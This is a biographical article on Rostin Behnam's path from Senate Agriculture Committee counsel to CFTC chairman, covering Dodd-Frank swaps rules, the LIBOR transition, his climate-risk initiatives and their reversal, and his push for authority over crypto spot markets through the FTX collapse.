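# Rostin Behnam's career, from Senate counsel to chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission

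## Education, legal work and the Senate Agriculture Committee, to 2017

Rostin Behnam is an American lawyer who led the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the independent federal agency that regulates futures, swaps and some options, from January 2021 to January 2025. He spent six years as an aide to Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the CFTC, before joining the agency as a commissioner on September 6, 2017. Donald Trump, a Republican, appointed him to the commission, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, nominated him to lead it. Its members elected him acting chairman effective January 21, 2021, and he took the oath as the 15th chairman on January 4, 2022, according to Georgetown University's *Rostin Behnam*.

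### The agency and its markets

A futures contract is an agreement, traded on an exchange, to buy or sell a set amount of something at a set price on a later date. A farmer who expects to harvest 50,000 bushels of corn might sell futures on that amount in spring at $4.50 a bushel. If the price falls to $4.00 by harvest, the corn sells for only $200,000, but the farmer makes $25,000 by buying the futures back at the lower price. If the price rises to $5.00, the corn sells for $250,000 and the farmer loses $25,000 on the futures. The farmer ends up with $225,000 in both cases, ignoring fees and any gap between the local price and the futures price. This is called hedging, and it gives the farmer a known income in exchange for the chance of a windfall. The other party to the trade may be a food company that fears rising prices, or a speculator with no corn to buy or sell. Their trading also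 produces a public price for a crop that hasn't been harvested yet, a process known as price discovery.

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments over time. For example, a rural lender that borrows at a floating interest rate can pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the floating one, which protects it from rising rates. Futures and swaps are both derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Until 2010, dealers mostly negotiated swaps in private, or "over the counter", and regulators had little authority over them.

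An agriculture committee oversees futures markets through an accident of history, which Behnam (2017) traced back to 1921 in *The Dodd-Frank Inflection Point*, his first speech as a commissioner. Congress that year put futures exchanges under the Secretary of Agriculture. The Supreme Court struck down the law as a misuse of the taxing power, Congress passed another based on its power over interstate commerce, and in 1936 the Commodity Exchange Act set up a regulator inside the Department of Agriculture. When food prices jumped in 1973, Congress examined whether futures trading was to blame. It mostly attributed the rise to other causes but still rebuilt the regulatory system. A 1974 act created the CFTC as a stand-alone agency and widened the legal meaning of "commodity" from a list of named products to cover services, rights and interests of any kind on which someone might write a futures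 contract.

The CFTC opened the next year. At a hearing published as the House Agriculture Committee's *The CFTC at 50* (2025), Representative Glenn Thompson recalled that it was the world's first independent regulator specifically for derivatives. The House and Senate Agriculture Committees kept jurisdiction over it even as currencies, interest rates and market indices came to account for most of the derivatives market. A Senate lawyer who specializes in derivatives therefore works alongside the people who write crop insurance law, which is how Behnam came to work on both.

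The agency grew suddenly after the 2008 financial crisis. The first swap dated from 1981, between the World Bank and IBM, and the market had expanded for almost thirty years with little supervision. Behnam did not think that swaps alone had caused the crisis, or that regulating them would have prevented it, but he gave them a key part in it. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose Title VII handed most of the swaps market to the CFTC and imposed four main changes:

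- Standardized swaps must go through a clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller, collects collateral from both and makes good if one of them defaults.
- Most of those swaps must trade on an exchange or a similar platform, where others can see prices.
- The parties must report their swaps to a data repository. Before 2010 regulators had almost no figures on the size of the market or on who owed what to whom.
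- Dealers must hold capital against losses, and swaps that bypass a clearinghouse need collateral, known as margin.

Businesses that use swaps to hedge their own commercial risk can claim an exemption from clearing. By late 2017 clearinghouses handled more than 80% of the average daily volume in interest-rate derivatives and in swaps on credit indices.

Five commissioners run the CFTC. The president appoints them to staggered five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president also picks one of the five as chairman, and the Senate votes on that choice too. When the chair is vacant, the sitting commissioners can elect an acting chairman, which is how Behnam first came to lead the agency.

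### From a trading desk to Capitol Hill

Behnam graduated from Georgetown University in 2000 and became a proprietary equities trader in New York City, buying and selling shares with a firm's own money instead of a client's. He then studied law at Syracuse University. As a student he interned in the New York regional office of the CFTC's Division of Enforcement, which investigates fraud and manipulation. After graduating he went home to New Jersey to work for the state's attorney general, whose Bureau of Securities hired him. Project Liberty's biography of him lists private practice in New York City as his next job.

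Apart from the internship, the jobs whose subject is known dealt with shares and other securities, whose main federal regulator is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rather than the CFTC. Behnam told senators in *Statement of Rostin Behnam* (2017) that his legal experience had been "narrow relative to the true breadth of the CFTC's jurisdiction", and said this changed in his first few months on Capitol Hill.

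### Counsel to Senator Stabenow

He joined the staff of the Senate Agriculture Committee in May 2011, ten months after Dodd-Frank became law. Stabenow chaired the committee at the time and later, when Republicans held the majority, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority. At the July 2017 hearing, printed as the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Nomination Hearing* (2019), Pat Roberts of Kansas, the committee's Republican chairman, said Behnam's duties there covered agriculture, biotechnology, crop protection, the CFTC and nominations to executive posts. Behnam's official CFTC biography also lists matters concerning the SEC, the Treasury and the banking regulators. In *Our Charming Ways* (2018), a speech to derivatives lawyers, Behnam recalled that he rarely got far from the congressional campus, even for a few hours.

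Dodd-Frank was the largest part of Behnam's work on CFTC issues. Congress had set out what it wanted from the swaps market and left the details to regulators, who spent years writing rules. Behnam did not work on the statute, which passed before he joined the committee staff; Dawn DeBerry Stump, a Republican aide on the same committee and later a fellow nominee, had helped draft Title VII. His job was to follow how the CFTC carried out the law and to advise Stabenow. A Senate committee can question an agency's leaders, examine its nominees and change the law under which it works, but the agency writes the rules and senators cast the committee's votes. Behnam can therefore fairly be credited only with advice. Stabenow acknowledged that advice at the 2017 hearing, where she said it was odd to see him in the witness chair because she normally turned to him for counsel. Four years later, in the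 Senate Agriculture Committee's *Nomination of the Honorable Rostin Behnam, of Maryland, to Be Chairman* (2023), she recalled that he had handled CFTC issues for the whole committee.

According to FIA (2017), the futures industry's trade association, he also worked on reauthorization, the periodic renewal of the CFTC's mandate that gives Congress an occasion to amend the law. The committee approved a reauthorization package in the 2015–2016 Congress. Roberts said the committee had tried to settle two disputes left over from Dodd-Frank, about which firms must register as swap dealers and what counts as a genuine hedge. Both were still unresolved when Behnam came up for confirmation.

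Behnam spoke with most feeling about the collapse of two brokers, MF Global in 2011 and Peregrine in 2012. Farmers hedge through a broker and post collateral with it. That money still belongs to the farmers, and the broker must keep it separate from its own. At both firms customers' money was missing when the business failed, so farmers who had used futures to avoid risk were exposed to the risk of losing their collateral. The committee held hearings on both failures, and Behnam worked on them as staff and met growers who had lost access to their money. He told senators in 2017 that the abuse of customers' assets had been "egregious" and that customer protection had to be the commission's priority. Stump, who worked on the remedies with farm groups and clearing firms after leaving the Senate, said customer protection mattered because people will stop hedging if their collateral is not safe.

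Behnam came to farm policy almost by chance. As the committee began drafting what became the 2014 Farm Bill, which governs farm support, crop insurance and food aid, he took on two more subjects, biotechnology and crop protection (pesticides and related products). The Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration share regulation of both, and the work brought him into contact with producers from across the country. Stabenow led the Farm Bill through the Senate. Behnam describes his own part modestly and mentions only those two subjects, so the law's wider changes to crop insurance and disaster aid were more the committee's work than his.

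Behnam's role in the food-labelling law of 2016 is similarly unclear. After a long dispute over genetically modified ingredients, Roberts and Stabenow agreed on a national standard that overrides state labelling laws and requires manufacturers to disclose bioengineered food by text, symbol or scannable code. Behnam advised Stabenow on biotechnology, so he probably took part in the negotiations. But he claimed no role in the law when he listed his Senate work in 2017, and neither Roberts nor Stabenow mentioned it when they introduced him. There is firmer evidence that he worked easily with Republicans. He and James Glueck Jr., a policy adviser on the committee who was its Republican staff director by 2017, spoke jointly on "Advice on Working with Congress" at the 2016 Animal Biotech Summit, FTF News reported.

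Behnam told the senators in 2017 that farm policy had made the CFTC's history and purpose clear to him. He had good reason to say this to a panel of farm-state senators, but the farm lobby seems to have believed him. In a letter of July 25, 2017, published by the National Cotton Council (2017), agricultural groups gave Behnam and Stump their "strong endorsement." Some 25 organizations, including the American Farm Bureau Federation and the National Farmers Union, urged the Senate's Republican leader to confirm the nominees quickly.

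### The 2017 nomination

President Trump nominated Behnam on July 13, 2017, according to the FIX Trading Community's *Commissioner Rostin Behnam*. Trump chose a Democrat because of the party limit. The five-seat commission had only two members, the Republican acting chairman, J. Christopher Giancarlo, and a Democrat, Sharon Bowen, who had announced that she would leave. Trump had also nominated two Republicans, Stump and Brian Quintenz, a former fund manager. With Giancarlo, they would fill the three seats the law allows one party, so no Republican could take the remaining two. The law does not require presidents to give such seats to the main opposition party or to let its leaders choose the candidates, but presidents tend to take names from them. Behnam thanked Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, for recommending him and Trump for nominating him. The Senate also has a reason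 to accept this practice, because it often confirms nominees of the two parties together. In 2017 it was holding Stump back to pair her with a candidate for the fifth seat, according to a statement at a House Agriculture Committee hearing.

The three nominees appeared together on July 27 at a hearing that lasted less than an hour and a half. Members of both parties were friendly throughout. The hearing provides the fullest statement of Behnam's views from before he had a vote on the commission.

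Position limits cap how many contracts one trader may hold in a commodity. They are meant to stop anyone from dominating a market or driving prices through speculation alone. Dodd-Frank called for new limits, but after seven years the CFTC still had no final rule. All three nominees promised to finish it. Behnam said the question was how to do so, not whether, and named three details that would decide if the rule worked: the definition of a "bona fide hedge", which exempts farmers and merchants from the cap; the estimates of how much of a commodity is available for delivery; and the test for when several accounts count as one trader's.

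A firm that deals in swaps must register with the CFTC and follow a heavy set of rules unless its dealing stays under a "de minimis" threshold. The threshold was $8 billion a year in notional value, the face amount on which the parties calculate their payments, and was due to drop to $3 billion in December 2018. The parties to a $10 million interest-rate swap never exchange the $10 million, which is why Quintenz called notional value "a meaningless measure of risk". He feared that a lower threshold would push smaller firms to cut back their trading or leave the market, without making anyone safer. Behnam was the only one of the three nominees to support the scheduled drop, but he left room to change his position by adding that he would work to make sure the rule reflected the latest data. Agri-Pulse (2017), a farm-policy news service, wrote that the nominees appeared divided, while FIA stressed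 that all three wanted to study the data before any reduction. The transcript supports both accounts.

Giancarlo had bypassed the White House and asked Congress directly for $281.5 million, $31.5 million more than the CFTC was getting, to hire economists and examiners and upgrade its technology. Quintenz and Stump praised the care that had gone into the request. Behnam, a Democratic nominee, endorsed it outright, siding with Giancarlo, the Republican chairman, against the Republican administration's own figures. He argued that funding had not kept up with the agency's work after Dodd-Frank added a swaps market of about $500 trillion in notional value, and that the enforcement division had returned billions of dollars to the Treasury over five years. Congress instead appropriated $249 million for fiscal 2018, $1 million less than the year before, and Behnam complained about the figure in his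 May 2018 speech.

Behnam said that if nine of ten financial regulators had excellent cybersecurity and the tenth did not, the weak one could endanger the whole system. He wanted the CFTC to coordinate with other regulators through the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the body of federal regulators that Dodd-Frank created to watch for threats to the financial system. Automated trading came up only briefly, as one of the demands on the agency that called for more money. Senator David Perdue asked whether the CFTC could safely collect the source code of trading algorithms, but only Quintenz replied before time ran out. Behnam said much more about automated trading and artificial intelligence in later years.

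Behnam was most cautious when discussing cattle. Ranchers had complained for two years that futures prices were too volatile to be useful for hedging, and some blamed the CME, the Chicago exchange where the contracts trade. Behnam said he knew of nothing the exchange had done to disrupt the market. He pointed out to Senator Steve Daines of Montana that the exchange had already changed delivery locations and trading hours, and suggested that such changes could realign futures and cash prices.

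The Senate unanimously confirmed Behnam on August 3, a week after the hearing. It also confirmed Quintenz that day, and Giancarlo as full chairman. Behnam took the oath on September 6 for a term running to June 2021 (CFTC, 2017). The commission then had two Republicans and two Democrats (Mondaq, *Rostin Behnam Sworn In as CFTC Commissioner*). A few weeks later Bowen left, and Behnam became the only Democrat on a commission of three.

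## Commissioner from 2017, and climate change as a financial risk

The Senate filled the commission's two empty seats in 2018, giving Behnam one vote of five. Republicans held the majority throughout the Trump administration and could adopt rules without him. A commissioner in the minority can still publish a dissent, which the agency prints with the rule and which judges, members of Congress and later commissioners can use. Behnam published one in October 2020, when the commission finally adopted the position limits he had promised senators in 2017 to help finish. Three Republicans voted for the rule, while Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, the other Democrat, voted against it.

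A commissioner can also sponsor one of the CFTC's advisory committees, panels of outside experts from exchanges, banks, trading firms and public interest groups. The committees cannot make rules, but the sponsor sets much of the agenda, so a minority commissioner can have experts study a subject that the majority has no plans to regulate. Behnam sponsored the Market Risk Advisory Committee. According to his official CFTC biography, its subjects under him included the safety of clearinghouses, the replacement of interest-rate benchmarks and, from the summer of 2019, climate change.

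### Replacing LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was a daily estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. A panel of banks submitted figures, and an administrator discarded the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, from interest-rate swaps to home loans, were tied to the result. For a firm that received LIBOR on swaps with a notional value of $10 billion, a rise of one hundredth of a percentage point was worth $1 million a year. Traders therefore had a motive to press the colleagues who submitted the figures, and from 2012 regulators fined a series of banks for rigging the rate. Even honest submissions were partly guesswork, because banks had largely stopped making the unsecured loans that LIBOR was supposed to measure.

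The American replacement for LIBOR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is calculated from actual overnight loans backed by Treasury securities. A group of banks convened by the Federal Reserve chose it in June 2017, before Behnam joined the CFTC. Moving the swaps market was harder, because a dealer who switched alone would find few firms to trade with. Behnam's committee set up a subcommittee on benchmark reform, which recommended in 2021 that dealers all switch on the same date that July. The main dollar LIBOR rates ended in June 2023. Stabenow credited the committee with "a leading role" in the transition, which is fair as a description of its work on derivatives.

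### The 2020 climate report

Climate-related market risk is the chance that climate change, or the response to it, will cause losses large enough to disrupt financial markets. One form, physical risk, comes from climate damage itself, as when a flood keeps a farmer from planting and the farmer then misses a loan payment. The other, transition risk, comes from the shift to a low-carbon economy. A bank might lend against a coal plant expecting it to run for thirty years, and lose money if cheaper power or a new law closes it after ten. Analysts call such a plant a stranded asset. In a February 2020 speech to crop insurers, Behnam named coal mining, power generation, and oil and gas as especially exposed.

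Behnam led the creation of a Climate-Related Market Risk Subcommittee in 2019. On September 9, 2020, it released *Managing Climate Risk in the U.S. Financial System*. Robert Litterman, a former head of risk management at Goldman Sachs, chaired the subcommittee. Its members came from banks, investment firms, energy and farm businesses, universities and environmental organizations, and they approved the report unanimously.

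The subcommittee concluded that climate change was a major risk to the stability of the US financial system, and that regulators already had much of the legal authority they needed to deal with it. The most prominent of its 53 recommendations was that the United States put a price on carbon, so that emitters would pay for each tonne of greenhouse gas. Investors would then see the cost of emissions in a company's accounts and invest accordingly. The subcommittee also recommended that every federal financial regulator build climate risk into its mandate and existing supervision, a recommendation Senator Kirsten Gillibrand read aloud at the 2021 hearing.

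Outside experts wrote the report, and the commission never adopted it. Many of its recommendations were outside the CFTC's authority, because the agency cannot tax carbon or direct other regulators. Readers could still easily mistake the report for CFTC policy. GlobalCapital's *CFTC report lays out radical measures to combat climate risk* attributed it to the agency itself, and Behnam's official biography describes it as the first such effort "from a U.S. government entity".

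Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, pressed that last point in 2021, complaining that Behnam had tied up agency resources in climate work and that the recommendations fell largely outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. "We are a risk management agency," Behnam replied. The CFTC had watched the weather for decades, he said, because floods, fires and failed harvests move the prices of the commodities behind its contracts. Bad weather can also close the delivery points where holders of grain futures collect their grain. He added that the agency had no climate scientists and did not need to hire any. His reply was a good defence of studying climate risk at the CFTC, but it did not answer the complaint about the recommendations.

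### Behnam's argument at the 2021 hearing

The exchange took place on October 27, 2021, when the Senate Agriculture Committee considered Behnam's nomination as chairman. Powell (2021) reported in *Climate issues dominate Behnam confirmation hearing for CFTC chair* that climate was the leading subject. Behnam made a coherent case across his answers to several senators.

John Boozman of Arkansas, the committee's senior Republican, asked Behnam what systemic risk climate change posed. Behnam first conceded that he did not think it posed one "at this moment". A systemic risk is one that could cripple the whole financial system, so his position was more cautious than the subcommittee's. So far, he saw "sub-systemic shocks", which do serious damage in one region without crippling the national system. His examples were floods in the Midwest, forest fires in the West and hurricanes on the Gulf and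 East Coasts.

He then explained how bad weather becomes a financial problem. The twelve months from July 2018 to June 2019 were the wettest on record in the Midwest. A farmer who cannot plant has no harvest to sell and may be unable to repay a loan, leaving a regional bank or credit union with the loss. Floods on the Mississippi also stop barges from carrying grain to the Gulf, which changes grain prices even for farmers whose fields are dry.

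Finally, Behnam expected extreme weather to become more frequent, and he worried about disasters that struck together or in quick succession. To take an example that is not Behnam's, suppose two regions each have a one-in-twenty chance of a disastrous year. If the disasters are independent, both regions will suffer one in the same year only once in 400 years on average. If the same weather pattern causes both, that could happen as often as once in 20 years. A lender that has spread its loans across the two regions is then much less safe than it looks. Behnam added that the crises of 2008 and early 2020 had shown how closely financial firms are connected, so a shortage of cash or a failure in clearing in one region could affect the rest of the country.

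The early steps of this argument are the strongest, since regional disasters plainly cause regional losses. The last step is more speculative. Behnam gave the senators no estimate of how many regions would have to suffer at once, or how large the losses would have to be, to endanger the national system. Federal crop insurance also pays many growers who cannot plant, which shields their lenders from part of the loss. But he was describing a possibility that regulators should watch, which requires less evidence than making a forecast.

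Boozman did not dispute that climate change had economic effects, but he asked about the danger of "moving too far, too fast" toward carbon neutrality. Behnam largely agreed. He called transition risk "arguably the most important challenge that we are going to face", because alternative sources could not yet meet the demand then met by fossil fuels. He also thought that moving too slowly would lead to larger disasters later. He therefore argued for a steady pace without specifying what it should be, which was perhaps as far as a derivatives regulator could go. Boozman had said at the start that he expected to support the nomination.

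Behnam wanted the CFTC to help businesses manage physical risk through new futures and other derivatives, and to support the transition, partly by helping carbon markets work properly. He often returned to "market-based solutions", according to FIA's *US Senate Ag Committee questions Behnam on climate, crypto* (2021). He answered "Absolutely" when Boozman sought an assurance that private parties, not the government, would buy and sell the credits in any carbon market.

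### From a staff unit to carbon credits

In March 2021, two months after becoming acting chairman, Behnam set up the CFTC's Climate Risk Unit. Markets Media's *CFTC Establishes Climate Risk Unit* (2021) described a group of staff from across the agency's divisions who would study how derivatives could help to price and manage climate risk, and engage early with new products the industry was developing. The unit had no rule-making power of its own.

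In June 2022 the commission published a request for information, asking the public how climate-related financial risk might affect derivatives and their underlying commodities. The request followed a 2021 order from President Biden that told financial regulators to assess this risk. It did not lead to a climate rule, and the CFTC shifted its effort toward the narrower subject of carbon credit quality.

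A voluntary carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of emissions that someone has avoided or removed. Companies often buy credits to offset their own emissions, though no legal cap requires them to. For example, a landowner might sell credits for leaving a forest standing. The buyer cannot easily tell what those credits are worth. They fail the test of additionality if the landowner never meant to cut the trees, since the payment changed nothing, and the test of permanence if the forest later burns down and the carbon returns to the air.

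These defects affect futures contracts through delivery. Suppose a contract lets the seller deliver any of several types of credit, some worth $10 and others worth $2. Sellers will deliver the $2 credits, buyers will expect this, and the futures price will settle near $2. The contract then does little to help a company hedge the price of the $10 credits. Vague delivery terms can also make a contract easier to manipulate, and US law forbids exchanges from listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation.

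Behnam announced proposed guidance on the problem in December 2023 at COP28, the United Nations climate conference in Dubai. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and John Kerry, the US climate envoy, welcomed it. The commission approved a final version in September 2024 and published it on October 15. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *CFTC Withdraws Guidance on Listing Voluntary Carbon Credit Derivative Contracts* (2025), the guidance was the first from a US regulator to set standards for derivatives on these credits.

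Under the guidance, an exchange that designs such a contract should look closely at the credits a seller may deliver. The main points appear in Beveridge & Diamond's *CFTC Withdraws Guidance on Voluntary Carbon Credit Derivatives*, another law firm's summary:

- Transparency: can traders find out which projects produced the credits and how the issuer calculated them?
- Additionality: would the reduction have happened without the money from the credits?
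- Permanence: could the stored carbon escape, and who makes up the loss if it does?
- Method and verification: did the project use a sound method of measurement, and did an independent party check the results?

The guidance explained how rules that already covered every futures contract applied to carbon credit futures. It was not binding and created no new listing standards. It could also affect the spot market in carbon credits only indirectly, since the CFTC does not supervise that market and can act there only against fraud and manipulation. An exchange could refuse to accept poor-quality credits for delivery, but their owners could still sell them elsewhere.

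Summer Mersinger, a Republican commissioner, dissented because the commission was devoting special guidance to products that hardly anyone traded. Fischer, Dumas and colleagues (2025), writing for Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the guidance in *On Earth Day, the Need to Address Climate-Related Financial Risks* but thought it did too little. They thought the market was still vulnerable to fraud and exaggerated environmental claims, and they wanted mandatory disclosures and benchmarks with set dates for measuring environmental results.

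The additionality test was also hard to reconcile with an answer Behnam had given Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas in 2021. Marshall, whose family farm had avoided ploughing for more than twenty years, wanted farmers to get credit for past practices as well as new ones. "Senator, you have my commitment," Behnam replied. A farmer who adopted a method decades ago, without payment, would struggle to show that carbon credits had caused the change.

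### Reversal since January 2025

Almost none of this work survived the change of administration. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order on climate-related financial risk. The same day, the commissioners elected Caroline Pham, a Republican, as acting chairman (CFTC, 2025). Two weeks later, Pham reorganized the enforcement division's nine task forces, one of which dealt with environmental fraud, according to *CFTC To Reorganize Task Forces and End ‘Regulation by Enforcement’* (Meister, Silverman and Varlan, 2025).

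The carbon credit guidance lasted eleven months. Pham withdrew it on September 10, 2025, when she was the only commissioner left (Bracewell, 2025). The CFTC's *Withdrawal of Commission Guidance* (2025) gives three reasons: existing rules already covered these contracts, the non-binding guidance had added no structure that improved transparency or made trading easier, and special treatment for one class of contract could confuse exchanges. The first reason is sound, and Behnam's commission had presented the guidance as an explanation of existing rules. The other two are hard to reconcile, because guidance with so little effect is unlikely to cause much confusion. The agency cited no case of confusion and no trading figures.

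Kathy Fallon of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, called the withdrawal "short-sighted" in the group's *CFTC withdrawal of carbon market guidance will weaken market integrity* (2025). Fallon argued that carbon markets can help the climate only if the credits behind them are good. Exchanges may still apply the same tests, and the ban on contracts that are easy to manipulate remains. On the day of the withdrawal, the Financial Stability Oversight Council voted to abolish its two climate committees, according to Mintz's *Trump Administration Continues Dismantling Government Organizations Focused on Climate Change* (2026).

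Michael Selig, who became chairman in December 2025, moved to undo the rest of Behnam's climate work in March 2026. In a March 9 speech to a futures industry conference, *The Next Era Of American Markets Leadership*, Selig (2026) disavowed the 2020 report on the commission's behalf and noted that the agency had never adopted it. He also abolished the climate subcommittee and announced that he was dismantling the Climate Risk Unit. A week later the CFTC formally withdrew the 2022 request for information on Selig's vote alone, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). None of this required repealing a rule, because Behnam's climate work had consisted of advice, staff assignments, questions and non-binding guidance.

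Selig called climate one of the "rabbit holes" that had drawn the CFTC away from its mandate, and said that existing powers already dealt with the risk in full. Behnam had not asked the senators for new climate powers either, but the two men disagreed about whether the agency also needed staff whose job was to look for climate risk.

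## Chairmanship and the push for authority over digital assets

Behnam became acting chairman on January 21, 2021, the day after Joe Biden's inauguration. Heath Tarbert, the Republican who had led the agency since July 2019, gave up the chair that day, and the commissioners unanimously elected Behnam to succeed him, according to CFTC (2021). Three of the five commissioners were Republicans, but the chair customarily goes to a member of the president's party.

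Biden nominated Behnam for the permanent post in September 2021. The Senate Agriculture Committee held his hearing on October 27, and the full Senate confirmed him without opposition on December 15 (CFTC, *U.S. Senate Unanimously Confirms Behnam as Chairman*, 2021). When he took the oath on January 4, 2022, only he and Dawn Stump remained on the commission. Four new members joined that spring, giving Democrats a three-to-two majority.

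In October 2022 Behnam also became a vice-chair of the board of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), where market regulators from more than 100 countries agree on common standards. IOSCO published 18 recommendations on crypto markets in November 2023, but each country decides whether to adopt them into law. In the United States that decision belonged to Congress, and Behnam spent much of his chairmanship asking it to legislate on digital assets.

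### The gap in the spot market

The CFTC has treated bitcoin as a commodity since 2015, so it regulates bitcoin futures as fully as corn futures. Exchanges and clearinghouses must register, brokers must keep customers' collateral separate from their own money, and CFTC staff can inspect all three before problems arise.

Someone who buys bitcoin itself is trading in the spot market, where none of this applies. As with carbon credits, the CFTC can sue over fraud or manipulation there, but it cannot make an exchange register, set rules for customers' money or send in examiners. Many states license crypto exchanges as money transmitters, under laws written mainly for payments. A futures broker that secretly lent its customers' coins to a sister company would break a specific rule, and an examiner might catch it early. If a spot exchange did the same, the CFTC would probably learn of the loan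 from an informant or from the exchange's collapse, and would then have to prove deception in court.

The same limit covers every physical commodity. At the 2021 hearing, Senator Marshall asked about natural gas prices, which had soared during a winter storm that February. Behnam explained that the agency had no jurisdiction over spot sales of gas unless someone had committed fraud or manipulated the price. This limit suits gas and wheat fairly well because most spot buyers are businesses that want the goods. But many bitcoin buyers are individuals betting on its price, whom financial regulation usually protects most.

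Dodd-Frank makes one exception, for commodity sales to retail customers who buy with borrowed money. The CFTC can regulate these sales much like futures contracts unless the seller makes "actual delivery" within 28 days. This provision played little part in Behnam's argument to Congress, but his successors based a policy on it.

### The case for new authority

In his prepared statement for the October 2021 hearing, Behnam asked the committee to reexamine the CFTC's authority over digital assets and, "if appropriate", expand it. He made the case in pieces, in answers to several senators, which the Senate Agriculture Committee printed in its transcript. Put together, it has five steps:

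- A large part of the market consists of commodities. Behnam valued all digital assets at $2.7 trillion the day before and classed nearly 60% of that as commodities, or about $1.6 trillion.
- No federal agency supervises spot trading in those commodities, because the SEC oversees only securities.
- Ordinary customers are at risk. Rising prices had drawn in retail buyers who saw the coins as a speculation, including people from communities that banks serve poorly. If the market kept growing, it might also come to threaten financial stability.
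- Lawsuits are not enough. Behnam described the CFTC's recent cases as "the tip of the iceberg".
- The market therefore needs a "primary cop on the beat", and the CFTC was prepared to take the job if the committee wanted it to.

The $1.6 trillion figure is the value of the coins at that day's prices, not the amount customers had paid for them. Bitcoin and ether, the two largest tokens, made up roughly 60% of the market at the time, so Behnam was probably counting little else as a commodity. By the end of 2022 the market had lost more than two-thirds of its value. The banking system came through the decline without a crisis, which weakens the argument based on financial stability, but customers' losses strengthened the argument for protecting them.

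The last step is the most debatable, because the need to fill a gap in the law doesn't show that the CFTC should fill it. Behnam conceded that the job would depart from the agency's historical role. The CFTC had mainly dealt with professional traders and with customers who reached the market through registered brokers.

### Objections and replies

The SEC had a rival claim to authority over digital assets. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, a transaction involves a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. A sale of tokens to fund the building of a network arguably meets that test. The Block's *US Senate confirms new CFTC chair* (2021) reported that Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, was preparing the political ground to treat the major crypto exchanges as securities exchanges.

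Behnam sought authority over only part of the market. He told Senator Sherrod Brown that the country had two market regulators and needed a structure "for both the securities and the commodities". That left open the main dispute, which was how to decide which tokens belonged in each category. In March 2023 Behnam told the committee that ether was a commodity; the following month Gensler declined to tell a House committee which it was. Congress also had a stake in how tokens were classified, because the Agriculture Committees oversee the CFTC, while Brown's Banking Committee oversaw the SEC. Reclassifying a token would therefore change which committee had oversight of it.

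Stabenow pointed out at the hearing that the CFTC was the only financial regulator without user fees to support it. For fiscal 2023, Congress gave it $365 million, against about $2.1 billion for the SEC. Behnam agreed that tight budgets had made it hard to recruit and keep staff, and he wanted any new duties to come with new funding. Fees on crypto firms could provide that funding, but only if Congress approved them.

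Critics of the industry also suspected, with some grounds, that crypto companies preferred the CFTC because they expected lighter treatment. A futures exchange can usually list a new contract by certifying its own compliance with the law, and The Block noted that many people had seen Tarbert as an ally of the industry. Behnam answered by promising tougher enforcement. He told Brown that the CFTC's practice of reducing penalties for firms that cooperate had become "a little bit out of balance", and that he did not want firms to treat fines as a cost of doing business. But he undercut this reply in September 2022 by telling an audience at New York University that bitcoin "might double in price" with a CFTC-regulated market. A market regulator should not be concerned with whether prices rise, as Behnam had told the senators when they asked about natural gas.

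### BitMEX and Tether

At the 2021 hearing, Behnam mentioned two recent cases, one for $100 million against an exchange and one for $40 million against a stablecoin. He did not name the companies, but they were evidently BitMEX and Tether.

BitMEX let customers bet on bitcoin's price with up to $100 of exposure for every $1 they put up. These bets were derivatives, so the CFTC already had full authority over them. The agency sued BitMEX in October 2020, while Tarbert was chairman, alleging that it served Americans without registering and failed to check who its customers were. In August 2021 a federal court ordered the companies behind the exchange to pay a $100 million penalty under a settlement.

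The Tether case bore more directly on the gap in the CFTC's authority. Tether issues a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and told customers that it held a dollar for every token. The CFTC's order of October 15, 2021 found that Tether had enough in its bank accounts to back its tokens on only 27.6% of days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018. Tether paid $41 million, slightly more than the figure Behnam gave the senators. The penalty came some three years after the end of the sample, which shows how long fraud authority can take to work. The case also gave the CFTC no continuing role in inspecting Tether's reserves. Stump supported the settlement but warned in a separate statement that the public might wrongly conclude that the CFTC regulated stablecoins.

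### The 2022 bill and the collapse of FTX

Stabenow and Boozman took up Behnam's request on August 3, 2022, when they introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. The bill would have required exchanges, brokers and dealers in digital commodities to register with the CFTC, keep customers' assets separate and guard against conflicts of interest. It named bitcoin and ether as commodities, left securities to the SEC and let the CFTC charge the firms fees. The fees addressed the objection about money, but the objection about the SEC was only partly addressed because the status of thousands of smaller tokens would still have been open to argument.

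One of its best-known supporters was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. FTX had also asked the CFTC to let retail customers trade on margin without a broker at LedgerX, a small registered derivatives exchange and clearinghouse that FTX owned. Software would check each account around the clock and sell off a customer's position as soon as the collateral ran short. Futures brokers objected, because a broker can give a customer time to find more money and absorbs the loss if the customer can't pay. Behnam had raised a similar worry in 2021, when he told Senator Tina Smith that cutting out intermediaries could remove layers of protection that regulators had built up. The CFTC asked for public comment and held a round table, but it had not decided on the application when FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022. FTX had passed billions of dollars of its customers' money to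 Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned.

Behnam testified about FTX's collapse before the Senate Agriculture Committee on December 1. He said that he and his staff had met Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, and his team ten times in 14 months to discuss the LedgerX application. Applicants do meet their regulators, and the CFTC never granted the request, so the meetings are not evidence of favouritism. But Bankman-Fried was also lobbying for a bill that would have enlarged the CFTC, and the meetings made it harder to present the agency as the natural choice to police firms like his.

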